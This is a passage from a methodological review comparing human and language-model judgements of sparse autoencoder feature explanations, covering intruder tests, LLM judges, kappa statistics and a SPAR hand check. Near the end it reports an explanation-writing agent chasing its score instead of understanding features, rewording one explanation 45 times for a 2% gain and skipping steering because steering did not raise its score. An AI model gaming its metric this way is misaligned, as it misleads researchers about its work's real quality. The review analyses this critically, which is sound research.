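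The raters' task differed somewhat from the scorer's. A detection scorer judges a window without knowing whether the feature fires there, but the wording of the fourth answer suggests that the raters could see which tokens were active. In fuzzing, the scorer also sees marked tokens, which may be why fuzzing agreed best with people. If the raters saw mostly activating windows, they also had little chance to notice an explanation that was too broad. For example, if a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" would look right in every window that activates it.

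It is hard to say how good 0.69 is, because the paper's main text doesn't give the number of raters or how often they agreed with each other. Noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them. If $R_h$ and $R_s$ are the reliabilities of the human and automatic scores (the share of their variance that isn't noise), then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_s}$$

An observed correlation of 0.69 would equal the true correlation if the ratings and scores were perfectly reliable, but with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, for example, the true correlation would be about 0.87.

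*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to write better explanations, includes a human test that is closer to detection. Three annotators read an explanation and two texts, one that strongly activates the feature and one with a similar meaning that doesn't activate it at all, and chose the one they thought activated the feature. With the paper's own explanations, they averaged 43.67 correct answers on 50 features, or 87%, where guessing would average 25. So people can use explanations like these to predict activation, even when the two texts have similar meanings. But the paper averages the answers for each method of writing explanations, so it doesn't show whether the features that people found easy also got high automatic scores.

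### Finding the window that doesn't belong

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose gave people and language models the same intruder test, which doesn't use an explanation of the feature. They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. Each question had four 32-token windows from the same tenth of a feature's activation range and a fifth, the intruder, which activated other features but not this one. They marked the active tokens in the four windows and about as many random tokens in the intruder. The person or model had to pick out the intruder, and random guessing is right 20% of the time.

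The test works well for features that embedding measures handle badly. For the feature that fires on "plus", the four windows might be about construction costs, potato bread, an interview and a recipe, but each would have "plus" marked, so a fifth window with "river" marked would be easy to spot. Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature is interpretable if people can grasp its meaning intuitively and use it to tell activating text from other text, even if no short phrase expresses that meaning.

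The authors took the test themselves on 56 features, mostly with 10 to 20 questions per feature. They got 65% right overall and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the test on the same features, its per-feature accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. With so few human answers per feature, noise alone would limit the correlation to about 0.9, so the agreement is about as high as this test could show.

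Agreement with people depends on the language model. The ordinary correlation between model and human scores was 0.77 to 0.84 for the four larger models and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 27% of the questions right. Features usually scored as less interpretable when Claude took the test than when people did. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because it suggests that the models aren't relying on patterns people can't see.

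Two people also answered 3 to 5 questions about each of 40 features. Their accuracies correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. All three probably answered the same questions, because noise would have kept the two people's correlation below about 0.6 if they had answered different questions about each feature. The 0.87 therefore shows that people agree about which questions are hard, but not that four questions are enough to measure a feature.

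People's accuracy on the intruder test correlated less strongly with the scores that depend on an explanation (0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection). Some drop is natural, since a clear feature can get a poor explanation.

Readers may also be able to pass the test without understanding the feature. Paulo and Belrose note that many features fire on several tokens in a window, sometimes next to each other, whereas the marks in the intruder are at random positions. A reader could sometimes pick the intruder just because its marks are scattered. If people and models both did this, it would raise their accuracy and probably their agreement too. Marking the tokens on which the intruder activates some other feature could avoid the problem, because all five windows would then have realistic marks.

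In a variant of the test, all five windows activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of the activation range. Llama 3.1 70B found a window from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest tenth 51% of the time. With one strong window among four weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. If most features had one meaning that was either present or absent, strong and weak windows would look alike and the model would score about 20% in both cases. Weak activations evidently look different from strong ones, so a human comparison that uses only top examples, as the vision user study did, covers only the clearest part of a feature's behaviour.

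### Two experts and a language model as judges

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare a language model's ratings with those of two experts. They built an agent, a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments, to describe features of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, the agent describes the text that activates it, the output it promotes, and the connection between them. For example, one feature activates on mentions of tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, so the agent describes the connection as a link from tourism to specific places.

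A second language-model call, the judge, rates the connection from 1 to 5. The lowest passing rating is 4, which means evidence from both the inputs and outputs clearly supports the connection. To check the judge, two researchers with SAE experience rated how plausible the connection was for 40 features, also from 1 to 5. Neither researcher saw the judge's scores or the other's ratings.

| Comparison | Same pass decision | Rank correlation |
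|---|---|---|
| Judge and first researcher | 38 of 40 | 0.81 |
| Judge and second researcher | 37 of 40 | 0.78 |
| The two researchers | 37 of 40 | 0.87 |

The judge agreed with each researcher on pass decisions at least as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. Its ranking of the features was slightly less similar to either researcher's than their rankings were to each other. Because the comparison covered only 40 features, the true rate of matching decisions could be as low as about 80%.

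Raw agreement can be high by chance if most features pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters had kept their pass rates but made unrelated decisions. The two researchers agreed on 92.5% of features, with a kappa of 0.83. These figures imply a $p_e$ of about 0.57, which fits a sample where roughly 70% of features passed. If 90% had passed, $p_e$ would have been 0.82, and the same 92.5% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.58.

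Liu and colleagues avoided a lopsided sample in their comparison with researchers by choosing 40 features with low, middle and high scores. To compare two language models as judges, they used the full set of 250 features. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated the final descriptions and made the same pass decision as the original judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 80.4% of the features. But at least 200 of the 250 had passed the original judge, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with it about as often. The rank correlation between the two models, 0.65, is more informative. It is lower than the original judge's correlation with either researcher, though the 40 features were more varied, which tends to raise correlations.

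The researchers agreed much less when they had to name the type of connection. They could label the inputs and outputs as having the same meaning, different but linked meanings, or no supported link. They chose the same label for 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.58. This makes one of the paper's main findings less certain, that inputs and outputs differ in meaning for 70.7% of the 215 features in that analysis. A language model helped assign those labels and the authors reviewed them, but two experts working independently would probably have disagreed about many.

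The agent also revises its descriptions until they pass the automatic tests, which raised the share of features passing all of them from 8% to 80%. An increase is expected because the agent is working to improve the same scores that measure its success, so the increase alone doesn't show that people would find the descriptions better. The human check is independent evidence, but it covers only the final descriptions and only the rating of the connection.

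### How much raw agreement shows

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, use GPT-4o to rate features rather than explanations of them. GPT-4o reads a feature's top examples and rates how consistent they are, from 1 for no pattern to 5 for a clear pattern without exceptions. On 100 features, human annotators' scores matched GPT-4o's for 91, differed by one point for 7, and differed by two points for 2.

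High scores were common, which makes exact matches more likely by chance. The rated features had already passed a filter for strong and repeated activation, and the average score for the paper's own SAE was 4.44. One distribution with that average is 60% of features scoring 5, 28% scoring 4, 9% scoring 3, 2% scoring 2 and 1% scoring 1. Two raters who assigned scores at random in those proportions would match 45% of the time. The observed 91% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.84, so chance probably isn't the main reason for the agreement.

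A bigger concern is that Zeng and colleagues don't say how many annotators there were, how often they agreed with each other, or whether they had seen GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o and the annotators were within one point of each other on 98% of features. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the two experts, who didn't see each other's ratings, were that close on 92.5%. The tasks differ, and judging whether top examples share a pattern may be easier. Still, agreement this close is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree on the same features.

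The same check compares how many features people and GPT-4o put into each of four categories, such as features tied to one word or to a concept. The totals were close (31 and 33 features for single words, 42 and 38 for concepts), but they could be close even if people and GPT-4o often disagreed about individual features. The published totals imply that at least 6 of the 100 features got different labels, and the real number could be much higher.

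In *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training method for SAEs, three annotators repeated the automatic judge's task on 30 features. Raw agreement was an excellent 97.3%, but the correlation for the same answers was only a moderate 0.74. This gap can easily arise when one answer is rare. For example, if two raters each say "yes" to 5.5% of items and disagree on 2.7% of all items, their correlation is 0.74. A rater who always said "no" would match either of them on 94.5% of items.

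The people in these studies are also unusual readers. Paulo and Belrose took their own test, and Liu and colleagues used SAE researchers. Both groups know what typical features look like, and authors who take their own test also know how its items were made. Ordinary users of a feature page may read an explanation differently, and no study here compares them with experts on the same explanations.

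### A hand check of 50 explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked delphi's explanations by hand in a 2026 forum post from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a mentored research programme. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the explanations for the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Each explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit in one or two short sentences, account for edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 (38%) failed at least one criterion.

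| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Lists tokens but misses a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Misses that the feature is about outputs | 7 | Describes the input when the feature anticipates words about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Uses 89 words for times and dates in formal event announcements |

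With 50 features, the true failure rate for this SAE could be between about 26% and 52%. The estimate also depends on the judgement of the people who chose the criteria, and the post doesn't report a second, independent check.

Explanations can get high detection and fuzzing scores even when 38% of them fail the criteria, because those tests measure only part of what the criteria require. An explanation that is too long or omits a feature's effect on the output can still predict which inputs activate the feature. These two problems account for 10 of the 19 failures. The other 9, or 18% of all the explanations, describe the inputs badly, and a good test should give them low scores.

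### Expert explanations with lower scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these failures. It can write text that should or should not activate a feature, sample weaker activations, and steer the model, and it costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. They also had interpretability researchers write explanations with Neuronpedia's tools, including prompt testing and steering. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all three sets of explanations on 27 features.

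| Score | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's summary compares the experts' detection score (58%) with average scores for the agent (82%) and delphi (84%), which are not like-for-like figures. The experts trailed delphi by 27 points on detection alone and by 16 points on the average of all three scores. They won on only one feature, so their lower scores on this test are clearly not due to chance, but the cause is uncertain.

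*The scorer may handle careful explanations badly.* Parkhamchuk and Payne think this is the most likely reason for the experts' low scores. They argue that the experts covered weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the top examples. They also argue that the extra qualifications made the scorer less accurate.

For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59%. Delphi's score implies that nearly all the activating windows contained "so far" and few of the others did. A reader who applied the expert's explanation would also accept every window that contained "so far", plus any that contained "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in random text. If both explanations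 were tested on the same windows, the expert's should also have scored close to 97%. The scorer must have applied it badly, or something in the prompt or formatting went wrong.

The embedding scores also fit this reading. They were nearly equal for all three sets, which suggests that the experts at least described the right kind of text. Unlike detection, embedding scores need no cutoff. If the qualifications made the scorer reject too many windows, detection would fall even if the scorer still gave the activating windows higher probabilities than the rest. Paulo and colleagues point out that detection can also use these probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Rescoring the 27 features that way would show whether the only problem was that the scorer's cutoff was too strict.

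*Some expert explanations may be wrong, or may describe something other than what the scorer tests.* An expert explained one feature as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative explanation would score about 50%, so the scorer systematically chose the wrong windows. The post says the explanation was accurate in manual testing but doesn't report an independent check. The scorer may have misinterpreted "nonstandard", or the expert may have been mistaken.

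The expert described another feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for delphi's description of the inputs. Detection doesn't test claims about outputs, so the low score isn't evidence against the expert's explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne call automatic explanations of such features wrong, but "incomplete" would be more accurate, because delphi's explanation predicted well which inputs activate the feature.

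Explanations by people don't always score badly. Paulo and colleagues found that their human explanations scored about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The SPAR experts wrote for a stricter set of criteria, which probably explains part of the difference. People also aim for different levels of precision when they write labels, so human authorship alone is not a standard of quality. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines labels that people wrote for an earlier research project. They average 2.98 words, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other feature.

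*The features may have no clean description.* Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the quality of SAE features limits how well any explanation can score, and they treat the experts' results as weak evidence of this limit. To examine this, they grouped the features by the share of each feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The table gives each group's average on the three scores.

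| Share on most common token | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

The best score falls from 91.6% to 76.7% as activation spreads over more tokens, as expected if some features are harder to describe. But feature difficulty can't explain why the experts did worse than delphi, since they were about 20 points behind even on features dominated by one token, which should be the easiest to describe. If feature difficulty put a ceiling on scores, the experts should also have scored about the same as the other methods.

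Low scores on the harder features could also mean that nobody has found the right description yet. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some features seem uninterpretable because most studies ask for an explanation in one attempt, with no chance to test and refine it. The SPAR agent had that chance and still didn't beat delphi on average, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the agent often tried to raise its score instead of understanding the feature. In one run, it reworded an explanation 45 times for a gain of 2% without investigating further. It rarely used steering, since learning about a feature's effects doesn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and delphi.

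Known faults in delphi are unlikely to explain the gap. The reuse of test examples that Chen found would help only delphi's explanations, but it added only about three points of accuracy in the earlier illustration. If the scorer had relied on the revealing marks in fuzzing, the experts' explanations would have scored well too.

In the SPAR results, which cover one SAE and one small scorer, detection and fuzzing gave low scores to explanations that experts had written with care. In at least one case, the explanation itself can't have been the reason. The sample of 27 features is too small to show how often this happens, and the post doesn't report how the features were chosen or how many experts took part.

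A human version of the detection test could separate the causes. People would judge the same windows using the experts' and delphi's explanations, without knowing who wrote them, much as the annotators did for *SAEExplainer*. If people did well with the experts' explanations and the language model did badly, the scorer would be the problem. If people also did badly, the explanations would be wrong or too hard to apply. If neither set worked on a feature, even after several attempts at a better description, it would be more reasonable to attribute the failure to the feature.
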